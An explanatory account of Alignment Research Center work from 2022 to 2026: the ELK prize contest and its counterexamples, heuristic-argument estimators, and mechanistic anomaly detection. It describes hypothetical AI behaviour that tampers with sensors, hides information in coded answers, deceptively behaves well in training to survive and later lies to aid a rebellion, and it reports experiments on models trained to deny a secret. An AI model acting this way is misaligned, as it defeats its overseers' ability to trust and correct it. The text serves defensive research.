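The contest offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK strategies and closed on 15 February 2022. An entry did not have to solve ELK, but it had to handle a published list of difficulties, all of which might occur together, including a translation that takes arbitrarily long to compute and tampering that no later experiment can reveal. If ARC had to add something new to the list to break a strategy, the entrant won at least $5,000. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. Once ARC posted another counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle it too.

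Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight people a total of $70,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not take the money because he was a board member. The final winners included Beth Barnes, whom ARC hired that year, and Jacob Hilton, who later joined its theory team.

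The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most entrants had explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC was surprised by how much the proposals converged. The table lists the main families of proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
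|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The same video can come from a safe diamond or a stolen one | The reporter uses the state as a random seed and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalise a reporter that helps another model predict what people will say | A human simulator contains a model of people | The reporter scrambles that model so that nothing else can use it |
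| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | Honest answers carry information in a simple form | The reporter passes the information in code |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A human simulator's answer jumps when tampering becomes invisible | A small change in the state may mean a large change in the world |
| Let the reporter read only a few parts of the predictor | The direct translator doesn't need the forecast video | It may take fewer parts to work out what people will believe than what is true |
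| Compress the predictor's state first | This might remove the details needed to guess people's beliefs | The best compression may itself simulate a human |
| Alter the predictor to change one answer, then check the others | Honest answers should have sensible consequences | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction and plays along |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each reporter needs only a small update to stay honest | A predictor may start to use a completely new way of predicting |
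| Let the predictor hand work to a model of human reasoning | A truthful description should get more useful help | The predictor invents a situation that makes the model do some other calculation |

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that answers should change continuously. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and present on the tenth. Training could penalise that jump if similar events always produced similar states inside the predictor. But a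 predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump instead.

Training a series of reporters resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system which learns honesty early will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that gradually adds a second way of forecasting. The reporter needs a whole new dictionary to translate the new method, even if that method has little weight at first, and simulating a human may be simpler. The reporter could then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest.

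### What a prize certified

ARC awarded prizes to proposals that it could break only by making a new assumption, so a prize did not mean that the proposal worked. ARC published counterexamples to the winning families of proposals along with the results.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI, for example one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought such hidden channels were almost always available, so a proposal that failed in this way earned at most an honourable mention. Some entrants prevented this by removing the reporter's choice of wording and requiring its answers to be consistent. To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide a message in what it said about facts that nothing else determines, such as what is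 happening on the far side of the moon, or in the details of a suspected theft. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

The distinction was sometimes very fine. Some entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter could read. The counterexample to these proposals had the same structure as the one about the careful robber but was not technically the same. ARC wrote that it was ambiguous whether these entries deserved a prize. Most of them included another element that needed a more complicated counterexample, which resolved the ambiguity.

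A prize therefore measured progress relative to a list that ARC had written and could extend. This was a reasonable way to reward people for finding gaps in ARC's thinking, but the number of prizes, 32, does not show how much closer ELK was to a solution. An idea that would have won in January could have failed in February if someone had posted its counterexample in between.

### Objections to the standard

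A strategy might have survived simply because the breakers ran out of ideas. The contest gives some indication of how thorough they were, since nearly two hundred outside attempts produced mostly familiar approaches. ARC may already have considered many of the possible approaches, or entrants may have thought alike because they had all read the same long report and worked from the same list of counterexamples. The second explanation seems at least as likely, so the similarity of the entries is only weak evidence that nothing important was missing.

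ARC also set the problem, chose the counterexamples and judged the results. One early winner, replying to the contest announcement, disputed ARC's counterexample to asking about imaginary sensors, but there was no independent referee to settle the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. They tried to use only strategies and counterexamples that they could make more precise on request, and counted it as a failure if they couldn't. They wrote that they therefore rarely had to argue about whether a strategy "really solves the problem". ARC also published its reasoning, so others could check whether a human simulator would have a smaller penalty in a given scenario. They could not check in the same way whether the scenario was plausible enough to count, and ARC made that judgement itself.

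A strategy that fails on paper may still work in practice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself allowed that extra sensors might be enough in practice. A researcher who drops an idea at the first possible failure may design elaborate protections against something that training never produces, when an experiment could have shown whether the danger was real. The builder may run that experiment under ARC's rules, but it would rarely be enough to rule out a counterexample.

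Christiano and colleagues would still use many of the ideas they had rejected if they had to attempt ELK immediately. They also thought the counterexamples would help people running experiments decide what to measure and which failures to watch for. This is a good argument for using the game as a source of ideas and warnings. It is a weaker argument for rejecting a strategy outright, because the game gives no estimate of how often the strategy would fail.

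Even a complete solution to ELK might leave some dangerous plans undetected. *Is ELK enough?* describes a case in which an AI builds a second AI that may later tamper with the sensors. A predictor might model events only until the second AI exists and never compute whether the tampering happens. An honest reporter could then fail to warn the owner because the predictor doesn't contain the answer. The owner could ask whether the plan involves building such an AI, but would have to think of that question first. The reporter would still meet ARC's condition, but the example weakens the hope that a few simple questions could make a powerful AI's plans safe.

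### Experiments on language models

Researchers have since tested how well they can extract hidden knowledge from real networks. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones, and measured how well the probes' scores separated the two. On this measure, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between prompts where the model was truthful and prompts where it was not, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

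This is close to the baseline strategy, and it worked fairly well, which is evidence that such methods can be useful in practice. It provides much less evidence about ontology mismatch, because the models were answering questions about things like arithmetic, in terms that people already use.

By 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had trained language models to use a secret fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it when asked. One of their most effective methods for uncovering the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed it. Tools for reading the model's internal activations also helped in some tests.

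In both sets of experiments, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew the right answers, so they could measure how often a method succeeded. The SmartVault's owner doesn't have those answers for the plans that matter most, and neither would anyone using these methods on a model whose knowledge exceeded their own.

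## A formal target for heuristic arguments, 2022

In November 2022 ARC took a different route from the experiments on planted secrets and published a paper about a question in mathematics. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether anyone could give exact rules for a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use all the time without proof. Mathematicians assume that two things are unrelated, make an estimate on that basis, and revise the estimate if someone finds a connection.

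In a short announcement with the same title as the paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK. The reason comes from the SmartVault example, in which the predictor can forecast the same video for a safe diamond and for a perfect fake. A program that could use a mathematical account of why the predictor gives a certain output might tell the two cases apart, even if the predictor's concepts mean nothing to people. In 2023, Mark Xu told the podcast host Daniel Filan that by a model's "mechanism" he meant something closely related to a heuristic argument.

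Christiano and colleagues thought that two existing approaches that also look inside a model, interpretability and formal verification, might both fail on large models. Interpretability usually aims for human understanding, but some models may work in ways people can't understand. Formal verification aims for proofs, and they saw no particular reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. A machine could check a formal heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument's conclusion would be uncertain and open to revision.

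### Twin primes below a million

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When the paper came out, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many of them, but it is easy to estimate how many there are up to a given number N. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. For N = 1,000,000 this is about 1 in 14. It is very hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. The presumption of independence is to multiply the two probabilities anyway, until someone gives a reason to think they are related:

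N × (1/ln N) × (1/ln N) = 1,000,000 / 190.87 ≈ 5,239

If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time. Two unrelated numbers would both be odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two unrelated numbers are both not multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but for x and x + 2 this happens only if x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², and the product of these factors over all odd primes is the twin prime constant, C₂ ≈ 0.660.

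| Divisors taken into account | Estimate below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| None (independence only) | 5,239 |
| 2 | 10,478 |
| 2 and 3 | 7,859 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 7,368 |
| All primes | 6,917 |

The true count is 8,169, according to PrimePages' *Twin Primes*. The first estimate is 36 per cent too low, and the fully corrected one is 15 per cent too low. Most of what remains comes from using 1/ln N for every number, when smaller numbers are prime more often (about 1 in 7 near 1,000). If the probability varies with the size of the number, the estimate becomes

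2C₂ ∫₂ᴺ dt/(ln t)²

which is 8,248 for a million, within 1 per cent of the truth. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured this formula, and Dubner (2005), in *Twin Prime Statistics*, presented statistics that support it for numbers up to 10⁶⁰⁰.

Adding arguments can make the estimate less accurate. After the arguments about 2 and 3, it was within 4 per cent of the truth. The equally valid arguments about 5, 7 and so on moved it further away, because they removed an error that had partly cancelled another. Christiano and colleagues expected this to happen even with an ideal estimator, so they did not require every argument to improve the estimate.

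They distinguished such errors from chance. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or several would not be surprising. An overlooked connection is more serious. The same calculation for consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, gives 5,239 prime pairs below a million and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A heuristic probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice something new.

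The connection can be much harder to spot. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. If cubes were scattered at random, it would almost certainly have some, though only about three with a and b up to a million. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. The chances of finding a solution at different sizes are therefore not independent, and accounting for this lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues thought such reversals were unusual. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, treating fourth powers as randomly scattered predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and a mathematician proved him wrong in 1988.

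### What a heuristic estimator is

A proof verifier is a program V that takes a statement φ and a supposed proof π. It returns "true" if π proves φ, "false" if π disproves it, and "?" if π does neither. A heuristic estimator is a program G that takes a quantity Y and any number of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess at the value of Y:

G(Y | π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

The 2022 paper's notation for this is an E with a tilde over it. For a statement, Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the guess is a probability. Both programs must be efficient.

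The verifier gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, and a single proof is conclusive. The estimator must give an answer even without any arguments. It must also combine arguments, since Alice may point out a reason to think Y is large and Bob a reason to think it is small. In the twin-prime example, assuming independence gives the default estimate of 5,239, and the facts about small divisors are arguments for revising it.

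This definition still allows very bad estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint of the proven bounds on Y. Suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1, and that nobody can prove anything else about them. This estimator would give 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The products always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. To exclude such behaviour, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have.

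| Property | What it requires | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant expectations | The guess for a constant c is c | Formal |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY \| …) = a G(X \| …) + b G(Y \| …) | Formal |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, some argument keeps the guess at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives | Formal, for a given proof system |
| Independence of irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X does not change the guess for X | Informal |
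| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Repeating or reordering arguments does not change the guess | Formal |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, G(XY \| …) = G(X \| …) × G(Y \| …) | Informal |

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and said that an estimator that had them all might still not be reasonable. Later work added to the list. For example, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

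The presumption of independence, which gives the paper its title, is one of the two informal properties. Formalizing it would require defining what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related. The efficiency requirement also matters more than its brief mention suggests, because a program that could calculate every quantity exactly would have all six properties and would not need heuristic arguments.

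An estimator must also accept good arguments, and Christiano and colleagues proposed a test for this. Each test case consists of a quantity X, a value μ, and an informal argument that X is about μ, such as the argument for the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶. The estimator passes if the informal argument can be written as a formal one, π, that keeps its estimate close to μ whatever other arguments it also receives, including deliberately misleading ones. The researchers could not define a "spurious" argument in general, but they reasoned that an argument that substantially changed the twin-prime estimate was probably spurious, because any real reason for such a change would be a major development in number theory.

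A programmer could pass any fixed list of cases by writing the answers into the estimator, so the researchers expected to publish more examples and keep a large private set for testing. They did not expect to run out of examples. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the problems, though they warned readers not to take the figure too seriously.

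### Cumulant propagation on a small circuit

The paper's best attempt at a general estimator is cumulant propagation, which estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit. An arithmetic circuit is a series of additions and multiplications, each using the results of earlier steps. The inputs are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

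Take two inputs, z₁ and z₂, and let u = z₁ + z₂, v = 1 + z₂ and w = uv. The simplest version of the method tracks only the mean of each quantity and treats them as independent. The mean of u is 0 and the mean of v is 1, so it estimates the mean of w as 0 × 1 = 0. The true mean is 1, because u and v both contain z₂ and so tend to rise and fall together.

Covariance propagation keeps track of this. The covariance of two quantities, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], measures how much the average of their product differs from what it would be if they were independent. Here Cov(u, v) = 1, so the mean of w is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct. The paper's example ends here. The error appears if the circuit then multiplies w by itself twice.

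| Quantity | Estimated mean, tracking means only | Estimated mean, tracking covariances | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w = uv | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w² | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| w³ | 0 | 16 | 42 |

To estimate the mean of w², the method needs the variance of w. It has a rule for the variance of a product, which assumes that the quantities being multiplied are jointly normal. For u and v this is true, so the rule gives the right variance, 5, and the mean of w² is 1² + 5 = 6. The next step needs Cov(w², w), and the method estimates it by treating w as if it were normal too:

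Cov(w², w) ≈ 2 × E[w] × Var(w) = 2 × 1 × 5 = 10

But w is a product and has a lopsided distribution, and the true covariance is 36, not 10. The method therefore estimates the mean of w³ as 6 × 1 + 10 = 16, when the correct value is 6 × 1 + 36 = 42.

The missing 26 is the third cumulant of w. Cumulants continue the series that begins with the mean, κ(X), and the covariance, κ(X, Y). The third is what remains of the average product of three quantities after subtracting everything that their means and covariances account for:

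κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Setting κ(X, Y, Z) to zero means presuming that the three quantities have no interaction beyond their pairwise ones. This extends the presumption of independence to cases where some connections are known. Cumulant propagation can track third, fourth and higher cumulants through the circuit and sets any it doesn't track to zero.

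Tracking all the cumulants takes a lot of computation. Even for pairs of quantities, the time grows with the square of the number of steps in the circuit. A heuristic argument for this estimator is therefore a list of the groups of quantities whose cumulants it should track. A good list is short and contains the connections that matter. Christiano and colleagues found that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than tracking means alone on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they reported no experiments. ARC later returned to the method for wide neural networks.

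Cumulant propagation satisfies all the listed properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and that the list leaves out Cov(X, Z). The method sets this covariance to zero and estimates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

A square is never negative, so its average can't be −1.2. The estimator could replace any such result with 0, but Christiano and colleagues considered this highly unsatisfying because it would discard the information that went into the estimate, and a simple version of the patch would break linearity. A better default in this example is to assume that X and Z are connected only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate 0.42. The same kind of failure occurs with higher cumulants, where they knew of no fix that avoided an exponential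 increase in computing time. Finding an algorithm without these defects was their research priority for formalizing the presumption of independence.

### Selected arguments

Whoever supplies the arguments can influence the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either value, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has made the estimate worse. This can happen by accident, or someone who knows all three values can do it on purpose.

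The twin primes show how large the effect can be. Under the rule that Christiano and colleagues propose for sums, checking a case changes the estimate by the difference between the actual value and the expected one. Suppose an estimator starts from 8,248 for the range below a million, and someone presents all 8,169 twin prime pairs, one at a time, but none of the numbers that fail. Each pair adds almost 1, so the estimate rises above 16,000, about twice the true count, even though every argument is correct. The example also exposes a gap in the proposed test, which allows any number of additional arguments. For the range below 2²⁵⁶, the test as written would count a list of pairs long enough to matter, although nobody could produce one.

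Christiano and colleagues looked at several ways to limit the damage and found a counterexample to each. Considering more arguments does not always help, because in some infinite sums with a finite total, someone can always push the estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to reveal next. Proving upper and lower bounds on the quantity may not help either, because the estimate can keep swinging between the bounds forever.

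Letting two sides take turns revealing terms can also fail. For example, in a long weighted sum, each term might be a weight times either 2, with probability 1/3, or −1, with probability 2/3, so that the terms cancel on average. A debater who wants a high estimate can reveal a 2 on every turn, while the opponent can only reveal a −1. The estimate then grows without limit as the debate continues, although the true sum is finite.

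They concluded that anyone using arguments from an untrusted source would need to consider how that source chose them, which a heuristic estimator as defined cannot do. They still thought the estimator's guesses would be reasonable when nobody had selected the arguments to mislead. The problem also seemed to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities. If it affected ordinary ones too, they wrote, this would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments".

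### From stories about AI to mathematical requirements

Christiano and colleagues credited the presumption of independence to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had described it in essentially the same form in 2012. Their stated purpose was to clarify the problem of formalizing it. They introduced a definition and left three problems open: to find any estimator with the desired properties, to formalize as many intuitively valid arguments as possible, and to find better estimators for how often a logical circuit outputs 1. They offered cumulant propagation mainly as an example of what a heuristic argument could look like.

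The new standard made some failures much easier to establish. A proposal was now an estimator instead of a training strategy, so an objection could be a calculation rather than a story about how the proposal might fail. For example, an estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square is wrong because the square of a real number can't be negative. The standard was a serious attempt to state the precise problem that Christiano had hoped to find in 2021, though people still had to choose the test cases and judge which arguments were spurious.

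More importantly, an estimator could satisfy the paper's definition and still be no use for ELK. A program that estimates by random sampling would qualify. If it runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and gets 1 every time, this is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, but it does not explain why. The result could be the same if someone had scrambled the circuit to hide how it works. To tell the real diamond from a fake, ARC needed what the paper calls a deductive estimator, which works out the answer from the circuit's structure. Christiano and colleagues could not define "deductive" formally. Requiring the estimator to be deterministic would not be enough, because it could still run the circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs, which would not explain the output either.

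They acknowledged this gap in the last of the paper's six appendices, where they discussed AI. They wrote that ELK would require a deductive estimator, and that neither this use nor the other they had in mind, estimating the probability of rare catastrophic failures, was straightforward. They left most of the discussion to future articles.

ARC was less clear about the change in its standard. When it announced the ELK report in 2021, it recommended the report as the best way to understand its research methodology and its plan for solving alignment in the worst case. In 2022 ARC explained how the new problem related to ELK, but it did not explain in either the announcement or the paper whether the search for counterexamples would continue, or how much of ELK a satisfactory estimator would solve. The paper, which came out in November, also does not mention the earlier forecast of significant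 progress by the end of 2022.

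## Detecting when a model behaves well for the wrong reason, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 paper on heuristic arguments left most of its discussion of ELK to future articles. The main one, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, appeared the same month, on 25 November 2022. In it, Christiano wrote that over the past year ARC had come to work almost entirely on one idea from the 2021 report, which was to examine the reasons why a model's outputs are consistent. He called the new method mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). It checks whether a model's usual behaviour has its usual cause, instead of training a reporter to answer questions.

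### The diamond test

MAD starts with training cases from the SmartVault in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there. In these cases the predictor's forecasts follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. One explanation is that training rewarded accurate forecasts, and real diamonds look like this. MAD needs a different kind of explanation, π, which refers only to the predictor's weights and inputs and is heuristic rather than a proof. For a predictor that simulates physics, π might be that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, so they reflect light the same way in every frame.

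Someone then proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a video of a diamond. The test is whether π still accounts for the forecast. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The video stays the same only because the robber designed the fake to reflect light as the original did. The atoms did not stay in place, so π does not apply. It doesn't apply to a tampered camera either, because the camera no longer records light from the diamond. Even a replica accurate to the last atom would fail the test. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to change it, but the swap is a huge disturbance that happened to leave the same structure behind.

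A human simulator can't defeat this test with convincing answers, because nobody asks the model anything. In general terms, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let E[f] be its average over the training set. For a new input x*, MAD tries to determine how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in training. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. MAD looks for unusual processing, which can happen on an input that looks perfectly normal.

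Christiano hoped that the same test would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. In his example, a model that predicts videos wants to produce as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training because it works out that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. The model uses its knowledge of the world in both cases, but in training its predictions change when its beliefs change, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and after deployment they change with whatever helps the rebellion. If MAD flagged the difference, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough if a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could supervise the flagged cases properly.

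### When there are several normal reasons

A real network may have thousands of reasons for predicting a diamond, and its training cases may include some tampering. Christiano therefore proposed choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of training cases that could have a bad cause. A set of these reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in training. The system treats a new case as suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

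With ε set at 0.1 per cent, a selection must explain 99.9 per cent of the training cases. The figures below are made up to show how the rule works.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good selection leave it out? | Result for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.93% | No | Accepted |
| A clever defence stops a robber | 0.02% | Yes | Flagged |
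| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged |

The rule catches the tampering but also flags the clever defence, which the owner wants the AI to come up with. Christiano called this a severe problem, and David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, later raised false positives as one of his objections to the agenda. A commenter on Christiano's post, Vaniver, wrote that the important cases are typically ones where we want the AI to do things for unusual reasons. This seems right for ELK, since people need a powerful AI most for plans they could not have thought of themselves. False positives matter less for deceptive alignment, where a false alarm might lead only to an extra inspection.

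Christiano's proposed remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, both give normal readings together because the diamond is safe. The search now considers only explanations that account for this correlation in training and for each reading on the new input. It flags the input if any of these explanations doesn't also account for why the two readings agree there. If a clever defence has saved the diamond, any explanation of the separate readings has to include the diamond being safe, which also explains why they agree. But if a robber has faked both readings, an explanation can cover each fake separately and leave out the link between them. Whether this works depends on what an explanation is and how to divide one into parts, and ARC mostly set the idea aside until it could answer those questions.

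### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC worked through a smaller case in another post from late 2022, *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes at every step according to a few simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one square to the right and one down.

In the example, scientists who have never seen the grid receive readings from two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects a live cell on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they train a model that reproduces the readings. Internally, the model fills a grid at random, with 10 per cent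 of its cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps.

An explanation that treats every cell as independent predicts no correlation between the sensors. A better explanation includes gliders. A glider has a probability of about 0.004 per cent of appearing at a given place in the starting grid. The cells ahead of it will probably be empty, so it will pass A and reach B 100 steps later. This explanation predicts the pair of readings at a rate of about 0.004 per cent, 40 times the rate under independence but less than half the true rate. ARC considered the estimate poor but good enough for the example. To test whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings, one checks whether the glider's five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way.

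This explanation is short enough for a person to read, but ARC wanted a procedure that would also work on an explanation with trillions of parts. The example showed some of the obstacles. A machine that fires gliders might form by chance, and the test would flag its gliders as anomalies even though they are real, because the explanation covers only gliders present at the start. ARC acknowledged that a detector that rejects unusual gliders "would not constitute a solution to ELK". It hoped to fix this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, as with the camera and the pressure plate, but was "just not sure if it will work".

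A more technical problem could make the test flag every new input. Any new input has some rare, irrelevant property, such as cell 33,004 being alive and cell 40,092 being dead. Someone could split the explanation into one part for inputs with that property and another for inputs without it. Dropping the first part would barely change how well the explanation fits the training data, so the test would flag the new input. ARC hoped to prevent this by finding one explanation and selecting only from its existing parts, but it had no general definition of a part.

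### Whether anyone could find the explanation

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three tasks: defining an explanation, finding one that is specific enough, and checking whether it covers a particular case. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking explanations within six months. It saw finding them as the main technical risk because it had no simple reason to think this was feasible.

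Its argument for optimism was based on the size of explanations. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of one of GPT-3's behaviours needed no more parameters than that, a search might find it in about the time it takes to train the model. At each training step, a small improvement to the model would require only a small change to the explanation. A computer could use the resulting explanation even though no person could read it.

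The Game of Life is an apparent counterexample to the assumption about size. Its rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation for some correlation might involve a particular 250-cell pattern. ARC replied that such a pattern can only cause a noticeable correlation if it appears fairly often when the model runs, so a search that examines as many random grids as the model does should find it about as quickly. This is a good answer for patterns that arise by chance, but it covers only one example, and ARC said it had neither a strong argument for the general claim nor a convincing counterexample.

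ARC also considered the objection that it had moved the whole difficulty of alignment into the task of finding explanations. It answered that replacing a problem nobody can define with a search that has a precise goal is still progress. If the search proved impossible in the worst case, the work might still give interpretability researchers a clear target and methods that work in practice. Although ARC rejected proposals over a single possible failure, it wrote in the post that it expected decisive solutions to make up a minority of its impact.

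### Prime numbers and their impostors

Even with perfect labels, training could find a detector for tampering only if an efficient one existed. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examined this assumption using a test for prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, pick a random whole number a below n and check whether

aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n.

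Every prime passes the test. With a = 2, for example, 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a. With a = 2, 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the same test for different reasons.

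In ARC's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to a camera showing smiling people, primes correspond to people who are really happy, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Someone who has only the Fermat test might use AI to search for a large prime with some additional property. If few primes have that property and many composites do, the search may return a Carmichael number. Likewise, an AI that searches for plans with good-looking forecasts might choose tampering, even though nothing in its predictor distinguishes tampering from real happiness. ARC thought that such an AI could in a sense "not know" that it was tampering, but ARC still wanted to prevent this outcome, whether or not anyone called it an alignment failure.

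Better tests for primes exist, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which uses the fact that when n is prime, only 1 and −1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime. Primality is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that there is always an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart. But ARC knew of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one, and mathematicians had no better test until the 1970s. Training might find the Fermat test but miss the better ones, which are somewhat more complicated.

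ARC's "plan A" relied on the claim that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. ARC knew of no counterexample, but conceded that this was weak evidence, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for one. The post gave about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

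If the claim is false in the cases that matter, MAD fails, and so do the strategies in the 2021 report, since rewarding an honest reporter is useless if training can't find one. Interpretability would face the same obstacle. ARC proposed three ways out:

- **Better sensors.** Developers could add so many sensors, with AI help in finding their weaknesses, that tampering becomes harder than doing the task properly. ARC disliked relying on this, because the most capable AI systems might still "want" to tamper and be held back only by the balance of power.
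- **Detecting deliberate tampering.** Developers could make sensors hard enough to fool that no one does it by accident. The part of the AI that proposes plans might then have to represent tampering as such, even if the predictor does not. ARC saw no proof of this.
- **Assuming that the AI knows.** Researchers could define knowledge formally, design a method that works whenever the AI knows it is tampering, and then check that their AI understands its situation well enough.

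All three use facts about tampering besides how unusual it is. Relying on sensors would also bring back the kind of protection that ARC had chosen not to depend on in 2021, and a formal definition of knowledge was missing from the ELK report.

### The matrix completion prize

In 2023 ARC also worked on the estimators that MAD would need. Its earlier method could estimate the average of a square as −1.2 when it was missing one covariance. In that example, the known covariances form an incomplete table:

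| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | ? |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | ? | 0.9 | 1 |

Filling the gap with 0 produces the impossible estimate, but any value from 0.62 to 1 avoids it. A matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The table is very large for a wide network, so ARC needed a fast way to complete it.

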